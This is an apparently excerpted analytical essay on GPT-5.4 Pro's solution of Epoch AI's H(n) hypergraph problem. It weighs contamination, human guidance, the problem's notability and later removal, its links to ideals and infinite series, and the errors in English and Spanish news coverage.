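One Hacker News reader described the model's method as "trying every single solution until one works. Exhaustive search pretty much." Several people replied that humans solve hard problems by trial and error too. Another argued that if models worked that way, "we'd be sitting here waiting until kingdom come" for a significant result.

That last reply is correct for this problem. Brian had already calculated that brute force was hopeless at n = 15, and the theorem covers infinitely many values of n, which no search can check.

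A much smaller search may well have contributed to the result. A frame with four blocks has only 11 unknowns: the number of vertices shared by each of the six pairs of blocks, by each of the four triples, and by all four blocks. Each block can have no selected edge, one, or more than one, so a valid frame must satisfy 3⁴ = 81 inequalities. A short program can find the best values almost immediately. GPT-5.4 Pro's reply doesn't explain where its numbers came from, and some of the extra vertices it adds for particular remainders follow no obvious pattern, as one would expect if a program had picked them.

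But such a search is possible only after someone has reduced a question about hypergraphs of every size to one about four blocks. The substitution theorem, which makes that reduction, is an argument rather than the output of a search.

The program in the first reply builds its hypergraphs directly from a recursive formula, in time proportional to the length of the output. Nothing in the transcript suggests a month-long supercomputer search like the one Epoch had listed among its caveats.

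### Recombining known ideas

Another Hacker News reader wrote that "AI is a remixer; it remixes all known ideas together," and thought that a language model could produce only groups of characters that were common in its training data. Someone replied with a random string of letters and digits and asked for it in reverse. A model can easily produce the reversed string, even though it has never appeared anywhere. A third reader objected that this was beside the point, because new text is interesting only if it is also correct and useful.

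The self-described researcher replied that "the line between new ideas and existing knowledge is very blurry" and that most papers get new results by combining existing ideas. Another reader gave the example of Bitcoin, whose main components had existed for decades before someone combined them in the right way.

GPT-5.4 Pro's proof is a recombination in this sense. Its two main ingredients, the joining of blocks and the weights, appear a few pages apart in the 2019 paper. Brian and Larson knew that paper best and had not combined them, so doing so can't have been obvious, even if it looks like a small step.

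Epoch AI answered this objection in January, before there was a solution. It wrote that a system which adapts known results in new ways "needs no caveat", because much mathematical research does the same. Adamczewski and Bloom take a similar view of open problems in general, and warn that even famous ones may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. They add that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones. Brian's comment on the proof doesn't address the question directly.

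The Hacker News researcher's one reservation about AI was whether a model learns from its own discovery as deeply as a person would. The evidence in the transcript is mixed. GPT-5.4 Pro didn't examine why four blocks had worked better than two on its own initiative, but it found the general rule in one reply when the users asked it to improve the constant.

### The training data

One reader was sarcastic about a model "to whose internals we don't have access" solving a problem that might have been in its datasets. Another argued that because the problem was unsolved, the model must have "reasoned out a proof that does not exist in its training data". That doesn't quite follow, because a solution can be in the literature without specialists knowing about it.

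The same month, for example, Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.4 Pro appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work on one of the hardest problems in Epoch's older benchmark. The problem's author had not known the preprint existed.

Several facts make a similar explanation unlikely here:

- Brian and Larson introduced H(n) in 2019, so an older solution would have to be about an equivalent question under another name.
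- Brian had kept up with work on the problem and knew of no construction that beat k_n by a constant factor.
- The users told the model not to search, and its first reply cites no source. It did cite the 2019 paper later, after they had linked it.
- Epoch's problem page names no earlier source, and Epoch said that its decision to remove the problem in July did not depend on the content of the AI solution.

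None of this completely rules out that the construction came from an obscure source, and people outside OpenAI cannot inspect the training data. The 2019 paper had been freely available for years and was very probably in that data. It would have supplied the tools and the conjecture but not the construction.

Adamczewski and Bloom distinguish between reproducing a solution already in the literature, which is what people usually mean by contamination, and applying known techniques in a new way, which can be legitimate research. On the available evidence, the hypergraph proof is a new application of known techniques.

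Contamination is a much bigger concern for any test run now. The transcript, the write-up and the Lean code are public, so a model trained after March 2026 may have learned the answer from them. Epoch's repeat runs largely avoid this problem because they used models that already existed when the solution appeared.

### Tao's list of weaknesses

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao wrote that most evidence about AI's mathematical abilities does not come from controlled conditions. People announce successes and keep quiet about failures. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing power they used, how much humans guided the model, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom added another weakness, that nobody systematically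 compares different models on the same problems. Tao was writing about AI results in general, but the list is a good way to judge this one.

The evidence that the model did the work itself is strongest on human guidance, because anyone can read the prompts Barreto and Price typed. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that the prompts behind several more prominent results of 2026 remain unpublished. The repeat runs also provide a small comparison across models. Contamination is unlikely but cannot be ruled out.

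The record on unreported failures is mixed. Epoch had fixed its list of problems in advance, so nobody could try thousands of open questions and announce only the one that AI solved. By the time of the announcement, the benchmark had 15 problems, and AI had solved one. Epoch also disclosed the failures in its own early tests.

The record doesn't cover private attempts. Epoch had invited the public to try the prompts, and people who failed had little reason to report it. Epoch also doesn't say how many conversations Barreto and Price started before the successful one, or how many of the other problems they tried. Even a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries will produce a solution if people try often enough. The repeat runs suggest that the odds were much better than that, at least for the standard version of GPT-5.4.

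The failures have also become harder to find, because Epoch AI stopped displaying unsuccessful attempts on its website on 27 June 2026. Its current page for the hypergraph problem still mentions the failed repeat runs, but the table of unsuccessful attempts is in the archived copy.

The evidence is weakest on how much time and computing power the solutions took. Epoch's problem page gives no figure for the original conversation or the repeat runs. A Hacker News reader put Opus 4.6's solution at around 250,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and joked that restructuring some code at work had taken about half as many. If that figure is right, a successful run took fairly little computing. But Opus 4.6 failed in three runs out of four, and the computing used in those runs should be counted too.

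On Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, each attempt had a budget of $300. Only 3 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's attempts succeeded, so they put the expected cost of one solution at roughly $10,000. Nobody can calculate this for GPT-5.4 Pro and the hypergraph problem, because neither the cost of an attempt nor the success rate is public.

Tao says of proofs in general that mathematicians can help others digest a result by describing their false starts and how they came to the idea, but that current AI tools, especially proprietary ones, are "quite opaque about their own problem-solving process". The hypergraph transcript contains the model's finished replies but not the reasoning that came before them, so it shows much more clearly what the users contributed than how the model found the construction.

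### OpenAI's funding

One Hacker News reader asked whether the result reflected OpenAI's spending on "high publicity stunts" more than the quality of its model. OpenAI funded the original FrontierMath benchmark, Tiers 1–4, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* concedes that Epoch did not at first make clear what its agreement with OpenAI said about data access and ownership. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding before they took part.

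According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 of that benchmark and the solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4 with their solutions. Epoch withholds the rest to check whether OpenAI's models do better on problems the company has seen. It found no statistically significant difference for GPT-5.4 Pro.

This arrangement does not cover the open problems, which Epoch owns alone and launched with the Schmidt Sciences grant. Some of OpenAI's money does reach that benchmark because the company bought verifier access, but Epoch offers the same access to any buyer. The claim that OpenAI funded "FrontierMath" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which benchmark is meant.

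Access to solutions matters for Tiers 1–4 because a company could train its models on them, but Epoch had no solution to the hypergraph problem to share. A verifier could in principle help a company by automatically checking many attempts, and Epoch doesn't say when OpenAI bought access to the verifiers. But the advantage would be slight here, because the definition of a partition is public and any competent programmer could write a similar checker. Models from Google and Anthropic, which had not bought access, also solved the problem.

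## Whether the problem was important enough to matter

Even if GPT-5.4 Pro did the work itself, the result could still be unimportant because few people cared about the question. Very few mathematicians had studied H(n) before March 2026.

People who call a problem obscure may mean that it was easy, so solving it reveals little about the model, or that it was unimportant, so the solution adds little to mathematics. There is some evidence that the hypergraph problem was hard, but much less that it was important.

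### Brian's ratings

Brian assessed the problem for Epoch before any model had solved it. The current problem page no longer shows the details, but they survive in an archived copy of the page from Epoch AI:

| Question | Brian's answer |
|---|---|
| Mathematicians highly familiar with the problem | About 10, a majority of those working on the topic |
| Mathematicians who had made a serious attempt | 5–10 |
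| Time an expert would need | 1–3 months |
| Notability of a solution | Moderately interesting |
| Where a solution would appear | A standard specialty journal |
| Chance of it leading to more interesting mathematics | Fairly likely |
| Probability that the problem is solvable as stated | 95–99% |

These answers put the problem near the bottom of the pilot benchmark. According to Epoch AI's launch article, contributors' estimates of how many mathematicians had made serious attempts ran from 2–4 to 50–100, and their estimates of the time needed ran from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. The time estimate is how long the mathematician best suited to the problem would have to work on it full time to have a 50 per cent chance of solving it.

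Brian's answers are useful mainly because he gave them before the problem was solved, so he could not have inflated them to make an AI success look better or lowered them to make it look trivial. Epoch pays mathematicians for their problems, which gives them some reason to make a problem sound worthwhile, but Brian chose the lowest of the four notability levels.

The individual time estimates are less reliable. Contributors told Epoch AI that theirs were "quite possibly, no better than noise". Epoch kept them because the range was so wide that even rough guesses seemed informative. An estimate of 1–3 months probably distinguishes this problem from one that needs a decade, but not from one that needs two weeks or half a year.

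If the estimate is about right, it supports the sceptics' view. A problem that needs a few months of an expert's full-time work can stay open for seven years because no expert has the time. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the same pattern among Erdős problems, many of which received little attention and proved easy once someone made a modest effort.

Brian and Larson returned to the hypergraph problem several times without solving it, and Page's thesis produced a new construction that fell short of a constant-factor improvement. The problem was therefore not trivial for people who knew it well, but a strong specialist in extremal combinatorics who had never looked at it might still have solved it.

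After GPT-5.4 Pro solved the problem, Epoch AI wrote that Brian's plan to publish the solution, possibly with follow-on work, "matches his prospective assessment". This is weak confirmation, because both the assessment and the plan came from Brian. A better test would be whether a journal accepts the paper and whether other mathematicians use it.

### The removal in July 2026

Epoch AI removed the problem from the benchmark on 31 July 2026. It wrote on the problem page that the problem did not meet the benchmark's intended minimum notability, "regardless of the content of the AI solution". In the benchmark's change log, it added only that the judgement was made "in hindsight". Epoch did not say in either notice who made the decision or which features of the problem counted against it.

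Epoch also expanded the benchmark to 50 problems that day and removed two other problems, one about surfaces with many singularities and one about knots with unknotting number one, because it no longer trusted their verifiers to recognise correct solutions. Not all the problems removed in July were minor, since the knot problem had been the launch article's example of a breakthrough.

By then Epoch AI also had its editorial board and had defined the notability levels in writing. Epoch says a moderately interesting problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. It should also connect to broader questions, though it need not be a priority for any large research programme.

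The hypergraph problem fails the age requirement, since Brian and Larson posed it in 2019. It may also fail the requirement of two independent teams, because they and students did most of the known work on H(n). It is, however, connected to a broader question about infinite series. Epoch has not said that it applied these criteria to the problem, so the age requirement is only a plausible explanation.

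If age was the reason, the removal is weak evidence about the mathematics. A ten-year minimum is a convenient way to exclude questions that nobody has had time to attempt, but it does not measure how interesting a question is.

In January, Epoch AI called the benchmark "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness" of its problems. The caveats it listed did not include the possibility that it might later find a problem too minor. In July, Epoch AI explained that it had rated the new problems conservatively because "it would be disappointing to downgrade a problem's notability after it was solved", which is very similar to what it had just done with the hypergraph problem.

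The phrase "regardless of the content of the AI solution" answers the suspicion that Epoch removed the problem because it found the proof disappointing, but the solution could still have influenced the decision less directly. Once several models can solve a problem, it looks easier, and people may find it less interesting. Epoch's change log records one other removal for lack of significance, on 5 March, and that problem also had an AI-generated solution. Epoch may examine problems more critically once AI has solved them, but the same pattern would appear if it judged every problem by the same standard, because neglected problems are likely to be the first that AI solves.

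### What Epoch conceded

By removing the problem, Epoch accepted much of the sceptics' case. In January it had encouraged people to draw conclusions such as "AI has solved several moderately interesting problems, but no major advances". By Epoch's July standard, the hypergraph result no longer supports even the claim about moderately interesting problems. Anyone who cites it as the first AI solution in FrontierMath: Open Problems should add that Epoch later decided the problem did not belong there.

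Epoch AI's July newsletter, which announced the expanded benchmark, describes 50 "significant" problems, of which AI had solved three, but does not mention the problem's removal. The problem's page has a notice about the removal but still carries the label "Moderately interesting".

Epoch still lists the problem as solved by AI, and it did not concede that the solution was wrong or that humans had found it. It also did not call the result unpublishable, which was its reason for the removal in March, or make any new claim about difficulty. A hard question can interest only a few people, so the removal has little bearing on how capable the model was.

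A problem's importance affects how one should count AI successes. Epoch AI says the benchmark is meant to provide a "denominator", a fixed set of worthwhile problems against which people can judge how common AI solutions are. Removing a minor problem makes that comparison fairer if Epoch holds the unsolved problems to the same standard. If it removed only minor problems that AI had solved, the benchmark would make AI look weaker than it is.

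Notability is also partly a matter of taste. In comments published by Epoch AI, Bloom expects every mathematician to find the inclusion of some problems on the list baffling, and says that tastes differ even within the editorial board. Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician on the board, writes that he does "not care for" some of the problems, but defers to the specialists. For H(n), the specialist on record is Brian, who found the problem very interesting.

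Litt also thinks that many problems, especially those that ask for a new record, can be judged only in retrospect, by whether the solution did something new. Bloom suggests asking whether the methods solve other problems or change how people understand an area, and warns that the answer may take years or decades to emerge. The obvious place to look for such effects is the question that led Brian and Larson to H(n).

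### The question about ideals

Brian and Larson's 2019 paper is mainly about ideals. An ideal on an infinite set X is a collection of subsets of X that one can think of as small. Every finite subset is small, any subset of a small set is small, and the union of two small sets is small. In the cases that matter here, X itself is not small.

Two ideals are incompatible if X can be split into two parts, the first small according to one ideal and the second small according to the other. A subset chooses between the two ideals if it is small according to exactly one of them. Brian and Larson asked how many pairs of incompatible ideals are needed to guarantee that a single subset chooses between at least n of the pairs, and called this number I(n).

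The link to infinite series is direct. For a conditionally convergent series, a set of positions is small in the first sense if the positive terms there have a finite sum, and small in the second sense if the negative terms do. If a set is small in only one sense, one of these sums is finite and the other infinite, so the terms in those positions add up to plus or minus infinity. Therefore, given any I(n) such series, there is a single set of positions where the terms add up to plus or minus infinity for n of them.

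Brian and Larson then reduced the problem about ideals to one about labeled hypergraphs. Each edge carries a plus or a minus at each of its vertices, and the same edge may appear more than once with different labels. Every vertex must have a plus in some edge and a minus in another. Given a selection of edges, a vertex counts if it is in at least one selected edge and has the same label in every selected edge that contains it. I(n + 1) − 1 is the largest number of vertices such a hypergraph can have if no selection makes more than n vertices count.

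For H(n), a vertex counts only if it lies in exactly one selected edge. With labels, such a vertex still counts, because there is nothing for the edge to disagree with. But a vertex in several selected edges can count too. The limit of n is therefore harder to satisfy with labels, which gives

I(n + 1) ≤ H(n) + 1.

For the lower bound, Brian and Larson put labels on their trees. Wherever a tree forks, the edges that go one way have a plus on the stretch of trunk just below the fork, and those that go the other way have a minus. Each tip gets both labels because every edge appears twice. No selection makes more than n vertices count, so

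k_n + 1 ≤ I(n + 1) ≤ H(n) + 1.

GPT-5.4 Pro raised the lower bound on H(n), which is on the right-hand side of this chain. A larger H(n) allows I(n + 1) to be larger but does not force it to be. The best general bounds on I(n), about 0.72 n ln n from below and n ln n from above, have not changed since 2019.

Before this result, someone could have hoped to lower the upper bound on I(n) substantially by finding a better upper bound on H(n). The result shows that H(n) grows like n ln n, so that approach can now improve only the smaller terms. Improving the leading term for I(n) requires working with the labels directly.

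### Why the new hypergraphs don't carry over

Labeling GPT-5.4 Pro's hypergraphs, as Brian and Larson labeled their trees, does not also raise the lower bound on I(n). The approach fails as early as n = 12, in the frame with four blocks of capacity 3 and 13 shared vertices.

We use the five-vertex trees as blocks and choose one edge from each of blocks 1, 2 and 3, each with three vertices of its own. The frame has a vertex shared by exactly these three blocks. There are only two labels, so at least two of the three edges agree at that vertex. Suppose they are the edges from blocks 1 and 2. If we keep only those two edges, their own vertices contribute 6, and another 6 shared vertices lie in just one of them. These add up to the limit of 12, and the vertex where the two edges agree brings the total to 13.

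All pairs of blocks play the same role in the frame, so the same thing happens whichever two edges agree, and no assignment of labels can avoid it. The argument also works for any Lubell frame with three or more blocks, provided each block has an edge as large as its capacity. Brian and Larson's trees meet this condition.

The trees avoid this difficulty because they have the inefficiency that the model removed. In the tree for n = 12, an edge from block 1 and an edge from block 2 leave six units of capacity unused. Once the edges have labels, these two agree on all six vertices of the main trunk, because they go the same way at the first fork. Those six vertices now count, which brings the total to 12. The problem about ideals therefore already uses the spare capacity that GPT-5.4 Pro exploited in the hypergraph problem.

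None of this proves that I(n + 1) equals k_n + 1. A different construction might beat it, and Brian and Larson suspected that both inequalities in the chain can be strict. The first case they could not decide was I(7), which is either 14 or 15. If it is 14, I(7) is smaller than H(6) + 1, and if it is 15, labelled hypergraphs can do better than the trees. The new construction does not settle which value is correct, since H(6) = 14 was already known.

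GPT-5.4 Pro's write-up does not address these questions. In their last message in the transcript published by Epoch AI, Barreto and Price told the model to "just isolate the problem about hypergraphs" and prove the lower bound for large n. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* also covers H(n) but not I(n).

### Infinite series

The original problem about series is one step further away. Write β(n) for the number of conditionally convergent series that guarantees a single set of positions working for n of them. Brian and Larson proved that

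2n − 5 ≤ β(n) ≤ I(n).

The second inequality can be strict, since β(3) = 3 and I(3) = 4. At n = 100, the 2019 bounds put I(100) between 412 and 513, but β(100) is only known to lie between 195 and 513. Nobody has shown whether β(n) grows in proportion to n, like the lower bound, or faster. A better constant for H(n) does not affect that question.

The paper's main theorem did not need a precise value for H(n) either. It states that I(n) exists, meaning that some finite number of pairs is always enough. To prove this, Brian and Larson only needed H(n) to be finite, and a short argument shows that it is at most n². They presented the sharper bounds as a refinement and wrote that the hypergraph problem "may be of independent interest".

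The setting is less obscure than the hypergraph problem alone suggests, because the work grew out of research in set theory. Brian and colleagues had expected to need uncountably many series before no single set of positions worked for all of them. They were surprised to discover that four are enough, and that discovery led to β(n) and then to I(n) and H(n).

GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that began as a tool for studying series. Specialists can use the result to see how far that tool can go, but it brings them no closer to answering the question about series. The main argument for the result's importance is that H(n) is a combinatorial question in its own right, and the theorem settles its leading term.

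### Publication and follow-up work

Brian's planned paper, which Barreto and Price may coauthor, does not seem to have appeared. In late November 2026, eight months after the announcement, Epoch AI's problem page still described it as a plan. Epoch had promised to add links to future work but had added none.

The delay is not strong evidence that Brian or anyone else has lost interest. Brian and Larson's 2019 paper took about two years to appear in a journal. Brian may also be waiting to include further results, since the plan mentioned "follow-on work spurred by the AI's ideas". But mathematicians usually circulate a preprint well before journal publication, and there is no sign of one. The proof is available only as the model's write-up and the Lean version.

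There is also no known research that builds on the result. Math, Inc.'s formalisation checked the proof and made it easier to reuse, but did not apply it to another problem. Brian had rated new mathematics as fairly likely because "the problem is rich enough that most solutions should open new avenues". Possible avenues include the smaller terms of H(n) and a construction for I(n) that takes the labels into account from the start. Nobody has published anything on these yet, but only about ten people knew the problem well, so it could take years for a paper to appear even if Brian was right.

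## How the news was reported in English and Spanish

Newspapers and science magazines seem to have published almost nothing about the hypergraph result. General web searches found no report of it in New Scientist, Scientific American, Quanta Magazine or the AI news site The Decoder, though such searches can miss short items. They found six pieces in English, all on small websites or blogs, and a trace of one in Spanish. None of the writers appears to have spoken to Brian or another mathematician.

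The gap in coverage is most surprising at The Decoder, which follows Epoch's benchmarks. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, it had already reported a score of 31 per cent on the hardest tier of the older FrontierMath benchmark, where the answers are known. Three weeks after Epoch announced the hypergraph result, Price used GPT-5.4 Pro to prove Erdős problem 1196, and The Decoder covered that proof, as did Scientific American, Nature and the BBC.

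### Where the six reports came from

The earliest known report is gentic.news' *GPT-5.4 Pro Reportedly Solves Open Problem in FrontierMath, With Human Verification*, which apparently went up on 23 March, the day of Epoch's announcement. Its only source was a short post on X by a user who tracks AI news. The writer knew the names of Barreto, Price and Brian but not which problem the model had solved. The report listed the problem's identity among the unanswered questions, along with how much the two users had guided the model.

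The writer still went on to a long analysis, concluding that language models are valuable in mathematics as research assistants and not as autonomous provers. The writer imagined people filtering many candidate solutions and feeding the results back to the model. The transcript that Epoch published shows no such process, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved the full problem in its first reply.

At least four of the other five pieces drew on a Hacker News thread headlined "Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem". AI Minor News' *Shocking Breakthrough* (2026), dated 24 March, gives that headline as its source. AI Paper Delta's short summary for engineers has the headline as its title, as does Gobea Alcoba's post on DEV Community, a blogging site for programmers, with an added exclamation mark. AI Beat's *When an AI writes the math paper* (2026), a blog post from the same week, quotes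 Brian's comments and reports doubts from the thread.

The sixth piece, remio's *GPT-5.4 solves its first open math problem from FrontierMath benchmark*, has no date. It cites Greg Burnham of Epoch as saying that the solution appeared correct but that the problem's author had the final word. Brian had confirmed the solution by the time of Epoch's announcement, so the writer may have relied on an earlier remark by Burnham. Anyone who reads the page now will wrongly think the expert check is still pending.

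Most of these sites have something to sell. AI Minor News carries affiliate advertising and a notice that AI "structured" the article and that its accuracy is not guaranteed. Gobea Alcoba's post ends with an invitation to hire a consultancy, and remio's with a download link for its AI assistant. Such sites gain from publishing quickly on whatever programmers are discussing, and have little reason to delay a post while they try to reach a mathematician.

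### How the reports compare with Epoch's account

The table sets five of the reports beside what Epoch AI published. A dash means that the report doesn't mention the point.

| Source | Problem | How long open | People named | Rating | Other models that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Lower bound for H(n) | Since 2019 | Barreto, Price, Jaff, Brian, Larson | Moderately interesting | GPT-5.4 (xhigh), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 (max) |
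| gentic.news | Not identified | – | Barreto, Price, Brian | – | – |
| AI Minor News | "Boundary values" of Ramsey hypergraphs | "Longstanding" | Barreto, Price, Brian | – | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 (max) |
| AI Beat | Lower bound for H(n) | "Years" | Barreto, Price, Brian, Larson | – | All three |
| Gobea Alcoba | A different problem | "Long-standing" | – | – | – |
| remio | Lower bound for H(n) | – | Burnham | – | – |

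The most important omission from the five reports is the problem's rating. Epoch's announcement mentions twice that the problem belonged to the "Moderately Interesting" category, but none of the reports mentions it. The mathematician who contributed the problem had given it this rating, the lowest of four. AI Minor News accidentally made this worse by calling the result a "Shocking Breakthrough" in its headline, because "breakthrough" is Epoch's name for the highest rating.

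None of the five gives the year 2019 either. "Longstanding" overstates the age of a question less than seven years old, especially in mathematics, where problems can stay open for longer than a lifetime. All five also omit Jaff, who elicited the second solution.

The reports that name Barreto, Price and Brian describe their roles more or less correctly. AI Beat says the two users guided the model with a "prompting workflow" developed on Erdős problems, which suggests something more elaborate than the four messages in the transcript. AI Minor News says a paper is "set for publication", although Brian only intended to write up the solution.

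AI Beat made the best use of the other models' success, pointing out that if several companies' models can solve a problem, the first solution was probably not a fluke. The writer called this "more significant than it sounds". That is a sensible reading, but the post makes the models look more reliable than they were. Epoch's announcement says that they could solve the problem "at least some of the time", and its test runs later showed that each of the three failed at least half the time. AI Paper Delta's opening summary says that Gemini and Opus "also confirmed it afterward", which sounds as if they had checked GPT-5.4 Pro's answer. A few lines later, the summary explains that they had solved the problem separately.

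### Errors about the mathematics

Gobea Alcoba's post is about the wrong problem. It presents the result as progress on the Ramsey number R(3,3;3), which concerns colourings. Every group of three points in a set of N gets one of two colours, and the question is how large N must be to guarantee three points whose groups of three all have the same colour. According to the post, the answer is unknown and "a significant open problem".

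The answer is in fact 3, because three points contain only one group of three, so there is no second group that could have a different colour. Epoch's problem doesn't involve colours, and its edges can be any size.

The post also attributes three quotations to Epoch, including a claim that the model found "the tightest known bounds for a particular set of parameters", but none of them appears on Epoch AI's problem page. Gobea Alcoba then says that Epoch has not made the parameters public, although the page gives the complete problem in the prompt. The page's web address ends in "ramsey-hypergraphs", and someone who had read little more than the address could easily have guessed that the problem was about ordinary Ramsey numbers. The post's cautious tone makes it look more careful than the excited headlines, but it warns readers against thinking that the model had completely resolved the problem,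 when the model had solved the full problem that Epoch set.

remio's page identifies the right sequence, H(n), and gets the bounds wrong. It gives n log₂ n as the old lower bound and n ln n as the value that many people suspected. But n log₂ n is the larger of the two, by about 44 per cent, so this would mean that mathematicians suspected a value they had already ruled out. At n = 100 the supposed lower bound would be 664, well above the proven upper bound of 518. The writer had lost a factor of one half, since Brian and Larson's trees give about ½ n log₂ n.

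The page also describes a three-step workflow in which GPT-5.4 Pro supposedly tested thousands of hypergraphs with Python scripts, adjusted the ones that failed, and then wrote the proof in Lean. The Lean part is wrong. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* makes clear that Math, Inc. wrote the Lean version afterwards from the model's ordinary written proof. The Python part is partly true, because Epoch asked for a Python function and the model later ran a computer search for small values of n. But nothing in the transcript shows that the model found its main construction by testing thousands of candidates.

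remio also places the hypergraph problem among the "Tier 4" challenges that had defeated earlier models. Tier 4 is part of the older benchmark, on which GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 per cent according to Epoch AI. A reader who mixes up the two benchmarks will think that this was one more correct answer on a test the model was already passing more than a third of the time, when in fact nobody had known the answer.

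Of the five, only remio reports the strongest part of the result, that the new construction matches the value people had suspected. AI Beat quotes the first four of Brian's five sentences but omits the last, which mentions "matching lower and upper bounds" and is the only hint in the comment that the model had done more than raise the constant. The post does give the correct bound H(n) ≥ (26/25) k_n, which is not on Epoch's problem page, so the writer had looked beyond that page.

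AI Beat's other two slips concern how the model worked. The post describes the solution as a Python program, "closer to computational combinatorics" than to a traditional proof. Epoch's verifier needed a program, but GPT-5.4 Pro also proved that its construction works for every n, and Brian checked that proof. The writer also says the answer took around 250,000 tokens, but in the Hacker News thread that figure was for Opus 4.6's solution.

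AI Minor News misquotes Brian. It changes "Now I see that it works out perfectly" into praise for a "perfectly functional" solution. Parts of the page are in Japanese, so the quote may have been translated into Japanese and back. That would also explain why the page uses "boundary values", a term from differential equations, for bounds on H(n).

A second quotation on the page changes the meaning more seriously. In it, humans call the upper bounds "too intricate to tackle". The phrase seems to merge two of Brian's remarks, one about the AI's approach and one about the upper-bound construction. Brian and Larson had already proved the upper bound in 2019.

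### Coverage in Spanish

A general search finds only one Spanish article on the hypergraph result, the original of Gobea Alcoba's post. According to a note at the foot of the English version, the post first appeared in Spanish on the website of the author's consultancy, mgatc.com, at an address that uses the English headline. If the Spanish text matches the English one, its readers learned about the wrong problem. The search could miss a short item in Xataka, El País, Infobae or another large outlet, so there may be other Spanish articles.

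Spanish-language outlets did cover AI mathematics later in the year when the problem was old or famous. In July, the Spanish newspaper elDiario.es published *¿Cómo ha resuelto una IA un problema matemático* (Farrés, 2026), about a question of Erdős's on points in the plane. The headline is a question about how an AI solved a mathematical problem that had resisted for 80 years, and the line below it mentions a prize from Erdős that had gone unclaimed for as long.

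The mathematics blog Gaussianos published *El día en el que las matemáticas cambiaron para siempre* ("The day mathematics changed for ever", 2026) on 2 December, after Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, obtained with the help of an unreleased Claude model. The post begins by joking that only someone living in a cave could have missed the news, whereas the H(n) result was not that widely known.

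### The attention given to problem 1196

Price obtained the proof of problem 1196 on 13 April 2026. Before the end of the month, Scientific American interviewed Price, Terence Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had worked on the problem for years, for *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Later coverage included heise online's *Creative solution*, which set out the conjecture in formulas, and a Nature feature on AI and mathematics that opened with Price working from home in southwest England. On 16 May, the BBC radio programme More or Less broadcast *Erdos Problem 1196* (2026), a nine-minute episode with Price, Lichtman and the mathematician Katie Steckles.

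The interviews provided details that nobody has for the hypergraph result. Lichtman told Scientific American that the model's raw proof was "quite poor" and that an expert had to sift through it to understand it. Tao liked the new idea but thought that "the jury is still out" on its long-term significance. Price said he typed in the problem on an idle Monday afternoon without knowing its history. He told the BBC that the model worked on it for about 80 minutes and that another copy then looked for errors.

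No reporter seems to have asked the people behind the hypergraph proof similar questions. Brian could have explained in one phone call how far the earlier attempt at the model's approach had gone.

The articles on problem 1196 also contain mistakes. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) calls Price an amateur from the United States and reports that Price gave the model only the problem statement, whereas Price told the BBC about "a clever prompt". In South Korea, Lee's *Unsolved math problem solved with ChatGPT hint after 60 years* retold a Gigazine article, saying that Price let ChatGPT generate ideas freely and then selected and refined the results, although Scientific American had reported that the solution came from a single prompt. Readers can catch these errors by comparing the articles with what Price and the mathematicians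 said, but Gobea Alcoba's readers could find the mistake only by going to Epoch's page and following the mathematics.

The BBC's story reached Spanish speakers in September, almost five months after the proof. BBC Mundo, the BBC's Spanish-language service, published an article that newspapers in Latin America reprinted. Prensa Libre in Guatemala ran it on 6 September as *El matemático que llevaba 7 años trabajando en descifrar un enigma* (2026). The full headline means "The mathematician who had spent 7 years working to decipher an enigma that an amateur solved". MDZ Online in Argentina ran it the next day as *El matemático que llevaba 7 años trabajando en descifrar un enigma*.

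The Spanish article opens with a close translation of the radio script from May, including the description of mathematicians testing their brains on fiendish problems. One change is that "appeared to solve" became "solved", which was reasonable because Lichtman and Tao had already reworked the AI's proof by then.

The headline also moved the focus from the machine to the disappointed expert. The day after MDZ Online's reprint, BioBioChile's *La IA resolvió en 80 minutos un antiguo problema matemático* (2026) moved the focus back to the machine, with a headline that means "AI solved in 80 minutes an old mathematical problem that an expert failed to solve in 7 years". At the end of the month, Linternaute's *Mathématiques : l'homme qui travaillait depuis 7 ans à déchiffrer une énigme* (2026) had a French headline nearly the same as BBC Mundo's.

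It is unfair to compare Lichtman's seven years with the AI's 80 minutes. Lichtman explained on More or Less that the first four years led to a proof of a related problem, Erdős problem 164, which became part of a doctoral thesis. Lichtman was also thinking about problem 1196 during that time and continued for another three years. Lichtman told the programme that the first reaction to the AI's proof was happiness, which the Spanish headline does not suggest.

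### Why problem 1196 attracted reporters

Both stories involved Price, Barreto and the same model, and only three weeks separated Epoch's announcement from the second proof. Brian and Larson had also been stuck for almost seven years. An editor could have run nearly the same headline in March, about two mathematicians who lost out to a hobbyist and an undergraduate.

Nobody writing in March seems to have known that Price was an amateur. Epoch's announcement gives no background on either user. gentic.news called them "researchers", and AI Beat called them collaborators. Their story came out only once reporters had a reason to talk to them. Even then, Scientific American's article recounts how the two started out with Erdős problems but leaves out their work on the hypergraph proof a month earlier.

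Erdős's name did a lot to attract coverage of Problem 1196, which also had a public website where mathematicians were already discussing AI solutions. The Decoder could quote Tao's opinion from that site's forum without interviewing anyone. More or Less spent part of its nine minutes on stories of Erdős turning up at colleagues' houses with dirty laundry. By August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) treated the Erdős problems as the source of AI's greatest mathematical successes. H(n) was linked to no comparably famous mathematician, and its main publicity came from the research group that ran the benchmark.

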